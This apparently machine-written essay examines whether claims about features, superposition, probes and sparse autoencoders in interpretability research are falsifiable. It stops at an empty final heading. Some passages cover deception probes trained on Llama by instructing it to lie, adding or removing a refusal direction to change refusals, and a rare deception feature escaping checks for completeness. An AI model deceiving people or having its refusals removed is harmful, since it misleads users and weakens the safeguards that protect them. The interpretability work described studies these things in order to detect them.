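# Falsifiable definitions of features, representations and superposition in interpretability research

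## Neurons, directions and the idea of a feature

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain how a neural network produces its output by studying the numbers it computes along the way. Engineers decide how a network learns, but they do not choose the computations it learns, and nobody can read these directly from its weights. Researchers usually describe the inside of a network in terms of features. A feature, in the loose sense common to most of the literature, is a property that the network represents, such as a sentence being in French or an image containing a curve. Much of the field also assumes that features correspond to directions in the space of a network's internal values, and that a network represents more features than this space has dimensions.

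Researchers have often stated these ideas so loosely that no experiment could count against them. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points to recent calls for stricter standards, including that claims be falsifiable. A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would show it to be false. To judge whether a claim about features is falsifiable, a reader needs to know something about what researchers measure and how.

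### Activations, neurons and directions

A neural network processes its input in a series of layers. For each input, a layer produces a list of numbers, called its activation. A language model produces one list at every layer for every token (a word or piece of a word), and in large models the list has thousands of entries. The list is a vector, a point in a space with one dimension per entry. A neuron is one coordinate of that space, so its value on a given input is a single number in the list.

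A direction is a vector in the same space that the researcher picks once and uses for every input. To measure an activation along a direction, one multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the products.

Suppose a layer has only two neurons, and on some input the first has the value 2 and the second the value 1, so the activation is (2, 1). The reading along the direction (0.6, 0.8), a vector of length 1, is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. A different input might produce the activation (0, 2.5), which gives a reading of 0 × 0.6 + 2.5 × 0.8 = 2. The first neuron drops from 2 to 0, but the reading along the direction doesn't change. Each neuron is also a direction, (1, 0) or (0, 1), so a researcher who works with directions can still look at neurons.

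Whether single coordinates deserve special attention depends on the layer. Most current language models are transformers. They alternate between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which transform the activation at each token separately. Inside an MLP, the network applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately, which sets the coordinate axes apart from all other directions. A common choice of function is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, has no such step. One could rotate that whole space and undo the rotation in the weights that read from it, and the model would produce the same outputs with different coordinates. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes the inside of an MLP as having a "privileged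 basis" and mostly reserves the word "neuron" for coordinates in such a basis.

### From neurons to directions

Early studies examined individual neurons. Barez and colleagues recount that researchers who inspected recurrent language networks by hand in 2015 and 2016 found neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) similarly examined neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier. One family of its neurons responds to curved edges, each neuron to a different orientation. When the researchers rotated an image that strongly activated one of these neurons, its activation gradually fell and that of the neuron for the next orientation rose. They also set the weights of a curve detector by hand, following their own account of how it worked, and the result behaved much like the original.

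This approach did not work for other neurons in the same network. One of them responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and Olah and colleagues could find no subtle property that the three share. They called such neurons polysemantic. These neurons also make the connections in a network harder to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 connections that nobody can consider separately. Language models have polysemantic neurons too. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found one in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. According to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a 2020 study of a small language model found an average of 3.6 recognisable patterns per neuron.

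Researchers studying word embeddings, which are vectors that stand for words, had always worked with directions because no single coordinate of an embedding is special. In a well-known result, the vector for "king", minus the one for "man", plus the one for "woman", lands near the vector for "queen". Olah and colleagues applied the idea to networks with neurons and proposed that features correspond to directions, which they described as linear combinations of the neurons in a layer. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) reviews one argument for this view, which is that researchers can often find a combination of neurons that encodes one feature even where the individual neurons respond to several features.

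Elhage and colleagues popularised two claims that much later work starts from. The first, the linear representation hypothesis, is that networks represent features as directions in activation space. The second is that networks use superposition, meaning that they store features along overlapping directions from which the features' values can still be read back, typically with more features than dimensions.

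When the directions of two features overlap, one feature can distort the reading of the other. Suppose the two-neuron layer represents one feature along (0.6, 0.8) and another along (1, 0). If only the second is present, with strength 1, the activation is (1, 0), and the reading along (0.6, 0.8) is 0.6 although the first feature is absent. This error is called interference. Elhage and colleagues argue that a network can tolerate it under two conditions. The features must be sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, so that they seldom interfere with one another. The space must also have many dimensions, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension. A nonlinear function such as the ReLU can then remove much of the small remaining error. Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks in which this happened, but said they did not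 know how far the result carried over to real ones.

Using directions therefore does not remove the problem of polysemanticity that led researchers away from neurons. As the *Polytope Lens* article points out, if features outnumber dimensions, some feature directions must also be polysemantic, because a reading along one direction also picks up its neighbours. Polysemantic neurons also do not prove that a network uses superposition, since Bricken and colleagues found them in models trained in a way that ruled superposition out.

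### Probes

A probe is a small model that predicts a named property from activations. To build one, the researcher runs the network on inputs with and without the property, records the activations at some layer and trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart. The researcher then tests the classifier on inputs not used in training. A linear classifier learns a direction and a threshold, and it classifies an input as having the property if the input's reading along that direction exceeds the threshold.

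The simplest way to compute the direction is to average the activations of each group and subtract one average from the other, which gives the difference of means. Another way is to use logistic regression to find the boundary that best separates the groups, then take the direction perpendicular to it. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, used both methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model from Meta. For their deception probe, they presented each of 306 true statements twice as the model's own response, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive. They cut the last five words off each statement, so that it could still end in a truth or a lie, and recorded activations only over the remaining words. Since these words are identical in both versions, any difference in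 the activations must come from the instruction.

A successful probe shows that the activation contains information about the property, or at least about something correlated with it in the data. It does not show that the network uses that information. Barez and colleagues note that an activation can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

### Interventions

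To test whether a network's behaviour depends on some part of an activation, researchers run the network up to a chosen layer, change that part, and let the remaining layers compute from the changed values. They then compare the output with what the network produces without the change.

Ablation sets a neuron to zero or to its average over a dataset, or removes a whole direction from the activation. In the two-neuron example, the activation (2, 1) had a reading of 2 along (0.6, 0.8). Subtracting 2 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose reading along that direction is zero. Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activation. Adding 3 × (0.6, 0.8) to (2, 1) gives (3.8, 3.4) and raises the reading from 2 to 5. Activation patching replaces a value with the corresponding value from another input. If a second input gives a reading of 3, replacing the first input's component along the direction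 with the second's yields (2.6, 1.8) and leaves the rest of the first activation unchanged. If the output then shifts towards what the second input would have produced, the swapped component carried information that the later layers use.

Refusal is a common example. Researchers subtracted a chat model's average activation on requests it answers from its average activation on requests it refuses. Adding or removing the resulting direction strongly changed how often the model refused. Barez and colleagues warn against overinterpreting this result, because the model may also represent refusal elsewhere, and changing activations along one direction can disturb several features at once or work through pathways the model does not normally use.

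### Sparse autoencoders

Probes need a named property to start from. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs only a large collection of activations, and it produces a dictionary of directions without anyone saying in advance what they should mean. It has two parts. The encoder turns an activation into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. The decoder multiplies each of those numbers by a direction of its own and adds up the results, together with a constant vector b:

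rebuilt activation = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here d₁, d₂, … are the directions in the dictionary, and f₁, f₂, … are the encoder's values for this input. Training adjusts both parts to reduce the squared distance between the original and rebuilt activations, plus a penalty that grows with the sum of the f values. The penalty pushes most values to zero on any given input. Each dictionary entry, with its direction and value, is called a latent. Researchers then look at the inputs on which a latent has its highest values and try to identify what those inputs have in common.

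Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on eight billion activations from the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer transformer. Their dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 latents, and they studied one with 4,096 most closely. Its latents were generally easier to interpret than the neurons. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model from Anthropic, with dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructed activations explained at least 65% of the variance in the originals. One latent is active on references to the Golden Gate Bridge and on pictures of it, although the SAE was trained only on activations from text. About 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary were dead, meaning that they were never active on a sample of ten million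 tokens.

### What the tools leave open

People call what each of these tools produces a feature. Templeton and colleagues use the word for every unit of their dictionaries, including dead ones. Barez and colleagues require a feature both to predict a concept and to causally affect behaviour related to it, and most latents have never been tested for this.

It is unclear whether the tools find the same things. Even when they find the same direction, they can give different values for how strongly it is present. An SAE whose dictionary contains (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0) can rebuild the activation (2, 1) exactly by giving each latent the value 1.25, whereas a direct reading along (0.6, 0.8) gives 2. The extra 0.75 is interference from (1, 0). In real cases the directions differ too. Bajwa and Poesio computed directions for deception, high-stakes situations and sycophancy (telling users what they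 want to hear), and tried each one both as a detector and as a steering vector. For deception and high stakes, logistic regression gave the better detectors and the difference of means gave the better steering vectors. For sycophancy it was the other way round. The best layer for steering was sometimes well before the best layer for detection. So "the deception direction" in this model may refer to at least two different vectors, depending on whether it is used for detection or steering.

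Finding something with these tools does not show that the network uses it. An SAE learns to reconstruct activations, and its standard training does not take into account what later layers do with them. Researchers can intervene on a latent afterwards. Templeton and colleagues did so with some success, but wrote that they lacked rigorous methods for judging whether their latents faithfully capture the model's computations.

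Recent work on whether features are separate units at all has returned to the neuron, which earlier work had abandoned. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how a language model chooses between verb forms such as "is" and "are". They found that about 200 MLP neurons were enough to preserve the model's preference almost perfectly when they set all the others to their average values. SAE latents gave a similarly compact account. Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs partly because they measured the MLP's output, where the layer has already mixed its neurons together and an account of the same behaviour takes about a hundred times as many units. Some of the original complaint about neurons may also have been mistaken. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) cites a proposal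 by Cammarata that many neurons only look polysemantic because they generalise across related patterns.

Two different sets of units can thus describe the same behaviour about equally briefly, so we cannot tell from brevity alone which of them, if either, the network is made of. Bricken and colleagues raised the same doubt about their own latents, asking whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description". They took no side, but they found similar latents in separately trained models, which suggested to them that features have some existence beyond any one network.

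## What makes a claim about a network's insides falsifiable

Bricken and colleagues could leave open whether features are real partly because nobody had said what researchers should observe if features are not real. The philosopher Karl Popper (1902–1994) distinguished science from other kinds of thought by whether observations could contradict its claims, and researchers who want stricter standards in interpretability still start from his criterion.

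### Popper's criterion

Popper held that a theory is scientific only if it is falsifiable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Karl Popper* traces the idea to his comparison of Einstein's theory of relativity with the psychoanalysis of Freud and Adler. Einstein's theory implied that massive bodies deflect light. Earlier physics made this very improbable, so Eddington's measurements in 1919 could easily have refuted the theory. Popper could not imagine any human behaviour that would contradict Freud or Adler. He thought this meant their theories predicted nothing, though Freud's and Adler's followers took it as a strength.

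The criterion rests on a logical asymmetry. No number of observations can prove that all As are X, but a single A that is not X refutes the claim. A universal law therefore forbids something, as the conservation of energy forbids perpetual motion machines. One example proves a claim of the form "there is an X", but a failed search refutes it only if the search covered every place where an X could be. The strong linear representation hypothesis is the universal claim that all features are directions, while the weak form is only that some are.

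A network is finite, so some searches of it can be complete. If someone says that one of the 512 neurons in a layer responds only to French text, a researcher can check all 512. No complete search can test the claim that the network represents French somewhere, in some form.

Popper also wanted scientists to agree beforehand on which observations would refute a theory. He objected to changing a theory after a failed prediction merely to save it, which he accused Marxists of doing. He accepted that unfalsifiable ideas could still be enlightening.

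### From a label to a testable claim

Suppose a researcher looks at the inputs that most activate an SAE latent and labels the latent "coffee". The label could mean that the latent is active on text about coffee, that raising its value makes the model write about coffee, or that the model relies on it when answering questions about coffee. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) treats such a description as a hypothesis and points out that predicting a property, steering it and mediating the model's decision are different claims that need different tests. The researcher has to specify which claim is meant before anyone can test it.

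The claim must also specify which activations would contradict it. A latent for the concept of coffee should be active on "espresso" and inactive on "coffin", while the reverse might hold for a latent that stands for a string of letters. The same survey recommends tests that vary properties of the input that should not matter if the claim is true. For example, a latent for a grammatical property should still activate when the vocabulary changes, but a latent for a particular word need not. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) found no consistent way to tell from a latent's description whether the latent behaves as expected. It also warns that the examples in well-known demonstrations may not be typical.

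Finally, the claim needs a numerical threshold. "The latent is mostly active on coffee" is compatible with almost any result. A testable version might be that at least 90% of the passages on which the latent's value exceeds 1 will be about coffee, in a sample drawn by a stated method. A result of 70% would refute this version, but without the threshold a researcher could report 70% as a success. The right threshold depends on the purpose. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) note in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that a guarantee about a safety-critical system may need a far more precise explanation than monitoring or steering does.

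McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, tried this on a transformer with only 104,448 parameters, trained on sequences of three kinds of brackets. McCann's explanation of the network consisted of its own trained weights with a note of the role of each part. Before the analysis, McCann set four conditions:

- The network's output probabilities had to be within 0.0001 of those of an exact bracket-processing algorithm, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical.
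- The weights in the explanation had to match the network's, with a mean squared difference below 0.001.
- The predicted effects of changing single components had to correlate with the measured effects at above 0.99.
- The predicted effects of removing single components on the network's error had to meet the same standard.

The network missed the first condition by a factor of 1.74. Without the threshold, a researcher might have described this as close agreement. It met the other three, but McCann concedes that these passes are not evidence that the explanation is right. Setting a threshold in advance doesn't help when a test cannot fail, as was the case here. The weights matched because they were the same weights, and the predicted effects matched because McCann's formula was mathematically equivalent to the measurement. McCann had adopted it after an approximate formula gave predictions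 that correlated negatively with the measurements in three of five training runs. The conditions on predicted effects became real tests only when McCann used one network to predict the effects in others trained separately, and the correlations were then between 0.52 and 0.69, far below the threshold.

### Beating chance is weak evidence

Significance tests also have thresholds, but passing one may lend little support to the theory that motivated the test. Suppose a researcher thinks a model represents the truth of statements as a direction, and trains a probe that correctly classifies 540 of 1,000 new statements, half of them true. The null hypothesis is that the probe is guessing. A guesser would get 540 or more right only about 0.6% of the time, so the researcher can reject the null hypothesis.

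A probe that distinguishes true statements from false ones better than chance doesn't establish that the model represents truth. The probe would also beat chance if the true statements in the dataset happened to be slightly shorter, or contained the word "not" less often. To test whether the model represents truth, the researcher needs cases where that hypothesis predicts a different result from these rival explanations, such as true and false statements matched for length and negation.

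Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, made an early case for stronger hypotheses. They criticised saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that are "important" to a network's decision, and studies of what single neurons mean. They thought both of these popular approaches relied too much on intuitions from individual examples, which had in some cases led to illusory progress. They took one hypothesis and improved it in steps from "very weak" to "strong". A hypothesis that predicts only that a method will beat some baseline is still weak, because the method may do so for reasons unrelated to the theory behind it.

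### The argument for strict definitions

The case for defining "feature" strictly has three premises. A claim is informative only if it rules something out, the literature has no settled definition of "feature", and people can avoid a counterexample by changing what a loosely defined word covers. If all three are true, general claims about features tell us little until someone settles the definition.

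It is hard to deny that an informative claim about the world must exclude something. That requirement is weaker than saying every useful claim must be falsifiable. For example, the claim "some neuron in some language model tracks the length of a line" is informative even though it is very hard to refute, and a researcher can establish it by identifying such a neuron.

There is good evidence that the definition of "feature" is unsettled. Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions, preferred one that they admitted was slightly circular, and thought it important "to not prematurely attach to a definition". *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, directions and parts of circuits as things researchers call features, and attributes the ambiguity to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs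 Philosophy* (2025) includes "What is a feature?" among the open questions. In 2026, Barez and colleagues still took no position on the mathematical form of features. A paper can nevertheless make testable claims about features if it uses the word for the latents of one particular SAE. The ambiguity becomes a problem when the paper moves from claims about those latents to claims about the model's features.

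A small example shows how someone can absorb a counterexample. Suppose a layer has two neurons. One has the value 1 when a sentence is in the past tense and 0 otherwise, and the other does the same for questions. Later layers respond to whether exactly one of these two properties holds. It does for the activations (1, 0) and (0, 1), but not for (0, 0) and (1, 1). Along any direction (u, v), the readings are u and v for the first pair and 0 and u + v for the second. Both pairs have the same average, so neither can lie entirely above the other, and no threshold along any direction can separate them.

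This example refutes the claim that the network represents all its features as directions only under some definitions of a feature. A critic would say that the claim is false because later layers depend on a property that has no direction. A defender can answer that the features are tense and question form, which do have directions, and that the network computes the further property from them. The example would refute the claim if the defender had defined a feature in advance as any property on which later layers depend, but nothing could refute it if the definition had been any property that one can read along a direction. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that whether a representation is linear depends on what one takes the features to be, and that even their examples of nonlinear representations could count as linear ones with "more exotic features".

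The premises require a definition of "feature" for each general claim that depends on the word, but they don't require one definition for the whole field. This conclusion is narrower than the one some advocates draw. Claims that don't depend on the word can be tested without defining it, such as "Adding this vector makes the model refuse at least half of these harmless requests."

### Falsifiability as a standard for the field

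Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability as a field that produces model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable explanations. "Model-level" means that the explanations cover the network itself, without the prompts and tools around it. "Ontic" means that they refer to things that really exist in the network, not just useful fictions. "Causal-mechanistic" means that they trace, step by step, how the input leads to the output. Under this definition, an account of a network that no result could contradict would fall outside the field, even if people found it helpful.

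Where they give the definition, they explain the first three terms at length but not the fourth. Their idea of faithfulness partly fills the gap. They call an explanation faithful to the extent that its intermediate values match the network's activations at each layer. Two algorithms can give identical answers by different steps, so a researcher who compares only the answers cannot tell which one the network follows. An explanation that also specifies the steps is easier to refute.

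In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) see three common faults in current claims that a feature causes some behaviour. Changing the feature often affects several behaviours at once. The same change may work on one input and fail on a similar one. Several features may also seem to influence the same behaviour, with no principled way to decide which is the real cause.

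One of their examples is a model that translates English into Spanish and must choose a gender for "the doctor". Suppose that in the data used to study the model, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that is active on all these sentences might respond to doctors or to men. Only the first reading suggests that the model is biased. More data of the same kind can't distinguish the two readings, but sentences about female doctors or men in other jobs could.

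Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods on whether their claims are falsifiable, reproducible (other runs and similar data give the same result) and predictive (they say what will happen in new conditions), and find that none meets all three standards.

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
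| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

A concept bottleneck model first predicts a set of concepts chosen by experts and then bases its output on them. Claims about how it uses these concepts are easy to test because an expert can correct one and see whether the output changes as expected. In a study of knee arthritis that Lee and colleagues cite, such corrections improved the model's predictions from X-rays. This works for concepts that people supplied, but most disputes about features concern what a network learned without being given concepts.

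The ratings are rough because only claims can be falsified, and one method can support many claims. Attention, for instance, shows how much weight a model gives each token, which alone explains little about why the model produced an answer. But a researcher could use it to predict that deleting a heavily weighted word will change the answer, and that prediction can fail.

### Listing every feature to make a model safe

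Elhage and colleagues wanted to be confident that a model would never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive people. This goal depends heavily on what counts as a feature, because the most promising tool they saw was the ability to "identify and enumerate over all features". With a full list, researchers could work out what each feature does and how the features connect, and might then be able to say that the model contains no circuit (a group of connected parts that together produce a behaviour) for deception. They also hoped the list would reveal dangers nobody had thought to look for.

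A list of a model's features supports the conclusion "nothing in this model does X" only if the list is complete, because a missing feature could be the one that does X. A loose definition of "feature", such as "whatever is in an SAE's dictionary", is dangerous here because it makes the list complete by definition but gives no assurance about the rest of the model. If a feature is instead any property on which the model's behaviour depends, completeness is a substantial claim that is much harder to establish and that a single omission would refute.

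A researcher might test whether a list of features is complete by measuring how well the features reconstruct the model's activations. By this measure, the SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet may have missed as much as 35% of the variance. Even a much better score would not show that the list is complete, because variance is averaged over inputs and some features are very rare. For example, language models know about Elhage and colleagues, who guessed that they come up in well under one in a million tokens. If a feature were active on one token in a million and accounted for all of a typical-sized activation each time, leaving it out would reduce the explained variance by about 0.0001 percentage points. A list could therefore explain 99.99% of the variance and still lack a feature that is active only on the rare inputs where the model deceives someone.

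### The case against strict definitions now

One objection is that no observation can refute a single hypothesis in isolation. The physicist Pierre Duhem argued that scientists always test a hypothesis together with other assumptions, so a failed prediction shows only that at least one of them is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* illustrates this with the orbits of Uranus and Mercury. When Uranus departed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and proposed an unseen planet, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. They also proposed an unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, but Vulcan did not exist, and Einstein later explained the discrepancy.

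Interpretability has many such auxiliary assumptions. A network may represent a property even if an SAE has no latent for it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that using an SAE assumes that features are sparse and linear. The dictionary may also be too small, or the training data may contain too few examples of the property.

Popper eventually accepted that a theory rules out observations only in combination with auxiliary assumptions, and that scientists may revise these assumptions. He still rejected revisions made only to protect the theory. A good test of a revision is whether it leads to a new prediction that could fail. McCann found that an SAE trained on one network reconstructed the activations of a separately trained network less accurately than a constant guess would. This seemed to refute the claim that the two networks had learned the same features. McCann kept the claim but dropped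 the assumption that the networks use the same coordinates, and proposed that a single rotation relates them. After McCann fitted the rotation on one batch of activations, the fraction of variance the SAE explained in the second network was at most 0.025 lower than in the first. No rotation would have achieved this if the networks had organised their activations in unrelated ways.

The objection does weaken the idea that one counterexample should end a research programme. The philosopher Imre Lakatos noted that if astronomers had not found Neptune, they would have blamed the telescope or the atmosphere before blaming Newton's theory. Researchers may reasonably keep looking for directions after finding a feature that is not a direction. But they should then say which version of the linear hypothesis they still hold, since the claim that every feature is a direction has failed.

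Others argue that young sciences need loose concepts. Geneticists mapped genes along chromosomes decades before anyone knew what a gene was made of. Even Popper kept the idea that one false theory can be closer to the truth than another after David Miller and Pavel Tichý independently showed in 1974 that his definitions of closeness did not work for false theories. He argued that the concept was useful without an adequate formal definition. An early definition can also do harm by ruling out questions. If the field had defined features as directions in 2022, researchers could not have asked whether some features are not directions.

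Early geneticists could tell when they were wrong, because they bred organisms, counted the offspring and compared the proportions with their predictions. Interpretability needs at least this kind of test, and a working definition can provide it if researchers hold the definition fixed during an experiment and revise it afterwards. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, accept that a new field benefits from a free-form start, but think that this one now has enough experience to begin setting standards. They describe two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A third study later found that both were partly right, but that their methods made the results impossible to compare. They want minimal guidelines that are open to revision, which leaves room for concepts to change.

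A more radical reply is that definitions don't matter as long as the methods work. Barez and colleagues describe a "pragmatic" approach to interpretability that focuses on safety interventions and judges them on proxy tasks. If a direction helps detect deception, its users may not care whether it is a feature. This is the best argument for doing without a definition, because claims about usefulness can be falsified, often more easily than claims about representation.

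A successful test of usefulness shows only that a tool works under the conditions tested. Lee and colleagues cite evidence that the effect of steering varies widely between inputs, and that steering sometimes fails or has unintended effects. To expect a tool to work on new kinds of input, users need some reason to think that the network will process those inputs in the same way, which is a claim about the network's insides. Tests of usefulness also can't show that a list of features is complete, because a missing feature doesn't affect a test unless an input activates it.

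## What the word "feature" is taken to mean

Nobody can tell whether a list of features is complete without knowing what counts as a feature. Researchers use the word in several senses. It can mean a property of the input, such as the presence of a cat in a picture, or a part of the network, such as a neuron or a direction, which may or may not stand for a property that people would recognise.

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) list SAE dictionary entries, neurons, directions and parts of circuits among the things that researchers call features, all of which researchers can intervene on. They adopt a purely geometric definition, in which a feature is any subspace (a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent) of a layer's activation space. Claiming that a feature means something requires separate evidence. Even a randomly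 chosen direction is a feature in this sense, which is a problem only if someone assumes that a feature must have a meaning or that the network must use it. Most other definitions include one of these conditions.

### Functions, concepts and dedicated neurons

Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of "feature" in 2022. The broadest is that a feature is any function of the input. By this definition, "contains a cat" and "has an even number of brown pixels" are both features of pictures, whether or not any network responds to them. Because every function of the input counts, no finding could show that a candidate is not a feature. Elhage and colleagues thought this definition missed what was special about the features they had observed. The same features appear across models, and while "cat" and "car" seem to be features, "cat plus car" seems to be a mixture of two.

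The broad definition can still be useful if researchers choose the functions in advance. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) define a feature as an abstract, task-relevant property whose value is some function of the input, and they train networks to output features they have chosen. In one experiment, a small network received 32 binary inputs and had to output the value of one of them, which was easy, and whether the sum of four others was odd, which was harder. Before any training, a linear classifier could already read the easy feature from the network's last hidden layer with at least 98% accuracy. So being able to read a property from a layer doesn't show that the network has learned to represent it.

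After training, the network output both features perfectly, but the easy one accounted for much more of the variance in that layer. When Lampinen and colleagues plotted the activations along the two directions of greatest variance, they saw two clusters that depended entirely on the easy feature. A researcher who took these directions to be the network's features would have missed the hard one, although the network computed it and used it for a separate output.

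Another definition is that features are properties of the input that people can understand. Elhage and colleagues objected that this leaves out too much. If AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins, relied on a chemical structure unknown to science, that structure would not be a feature under this definition. It would become one as soon as chemists understood it, although the network had not changed. The definition is testable if researchers specify who has to understand the property and how they should demonstrate it. For instance, researchers could ask people to predict which new inputs have the property, and reject the candidate if nobody can.

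Elhage and colleagues preferred to define a feature as a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. Curve detectors qualify because they appear in vision models above a certain size. This definition doesn't depend on whether humans understand the property. It might exclude "cat plus car", because a larger network than InceptionV1 might have separate neurons for cat faces and the fronts of cars.

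The words "sufficiently large" make the definition hard to falsify. Elhage and colleagues explain in a footnote that something is a feature if it gets its own neuron at some model size. If researchers find no neuron for a property in a network with a billion parameters, the property might still get one at ten billion, so no finite network can show that it is not a feature. Elhage and colleagues also thought that arbitrarily large models could still keep many of their features in superposition, even if each particular feature got its own neuron at some size. They conceded that their definition was unhelpful for features that researchers have only hypothesised or seen in superposition, which they called the much more common case. A researcher could make the definition testable by naming a model size and a type of training data in advance.

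Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested the related hope that larger models would need less superposition and so have units that are easier to understand. They compared nine image classifiers with between 6.8 million and 89 million parameters. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it weakly, then said which of two further images activated it more. When the examples were photographs, they chose correctly about 80% of the time for every model, compared with 50% for guessing. No model had units that were easier to interpret than those of the smallest and oldest one, GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1). This counts against the idea that scale alone will soon make neurons easy to interpret. It doesn't refute the definition, because 89 million parameters may be too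 few and because a network could dedicate a neuron to a property that people find hard to recognise.

### Primitives, manipulable properties and latents

Interpretability researchers also describe features as the primitives of the algorithm that a network implements. They often compare their work to decompiling software, which means recovering a readable program and its variables from machine code. In this sense a feature is a variable that the algorithm uses, whether or not people understand it. Information in an activation that the computation doesn't use is not a feature. A proposed feature is also ruled out if the network turns out to compute its output in some other way.

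This definition assumes that there is one algorithm to recover, which is not obvious even for very simple tasks. Suppose a network must detect whether exactly one of two statements, X and Y, is true. Lampinen and colleagues point out that it could do so in at least two ways. It could compute "X or Y" and "X and Y", then check that the first is true and the second is false. Or it could compute "X without Y" and "Y without X", then check whether either is true. Both methods produce the same outputs from different intermediate variables, so a researcher has to look inside the network to find out which variables it uses. Nobody has a full account of the algorithm in a large language model, so a claim that something is a primitive there is very hard to confirm or refute.

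In practice, many researchers use a weaker definition, calling something a feature if it is a noticeable property of the input and if changing its representation changes the model's behaviour in a sensible way. Barez and colleagues give a more formal version, in which a feature is a geometric structure in activation space that predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it. A candidate fails if interventions on it don't affect the behaviour in question. Researchers have to decide what "sensible" means before the experiment, as they would with a numerical threshold.

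Barez and colleagues are inconsistent about whether a feature must correspond to a concept that people can understand. They define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information identifiable in different contexts, and add that it "need not admit a natural human description". But they also say they use "feature" for any representation that corresponds to a human-interpretable concept. A structure that AlphaFold uses and no chemist understands would fit their formal definition of a feature but not this usage.

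The easiest definition to apply is that a feature is a latent of an SAE, since one only has to check whether a candidate is in the SAE's dictionary. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* uses the word in this sense and treats the relation between features and human concepts as a separate question. But under this definition, an SAE with a different dictionary would yield different features for the same network, so claims about features are partly claims about the SAE. Joshi and colleagues note that a trained SAE's sparse reconstruction of activations does not establish that its latents correspond to a unique set of concepts. They also cite evidence that automatically written descriptions of latents, which may predict when a latent will be active, can score well even on random structure.

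### "Cat plus car" and the loop counter

These definitions disagree about particular cases, such as "cat plus car", an example from Elhage and colleagues. They also disagree about loop counters, variables that record how many times a program has repeated a step. This example is hypothetical, but a network that repeats an operation over several layers could contain one.

| Definition of a feature | Is "cat plus car" a feature? | Is a loop counter a feature? |
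|---|---|---|
| Any function of the input | Yes | Yes |
| A property people can understand | Yes | Not as a property of the input |
| A property with its own neuron in large enough networks | Unknown | No |
| A primitive of the algorithm | If the algorithm uses the sum | Yes |
| A property one can manipulate with sensible effects | Yes | No |
| An SAE latent | If the dictionary contains it | If the dictionary contains it |

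Manipulation does not rule out "cat plus car" as a feature. Suppose a layer represents cats along (1, 0) and cars along (0, 1). The reading along (1, 1) is the strength of "cat" plus the strength of "car". It predicts whether the picture contains either, and adding (1, 1) to the activation makes the network more likely to report both. People also easily understand "a cat or a car". Calling the sum a mixture requires evidence about the rest of the network, such as a later neuron that responds to cats but not to cars. If a network's only task were to decide whether a driveway was empty, later layers might depend on the sum alone, and then the sum would be the primitive.

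The loop counter is a function of the input only because the input determines every activation in the network. That function may not be one that anyone would think of as a property of a text or a picture. A researcher looking at the inputs that give the counter its highest values would probably see no pattern. Changing the counter might make the network stop a calculation too early, and the result would look like noise to anyone who did not know about the loop. Definitions that require a feature to be a property of the input exclude the counter. This makes them a poor basis for claims about everything a network might do, because a variable can affect the network's behaviour without describing anything in the input.

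### Red and blue eggs and cubes

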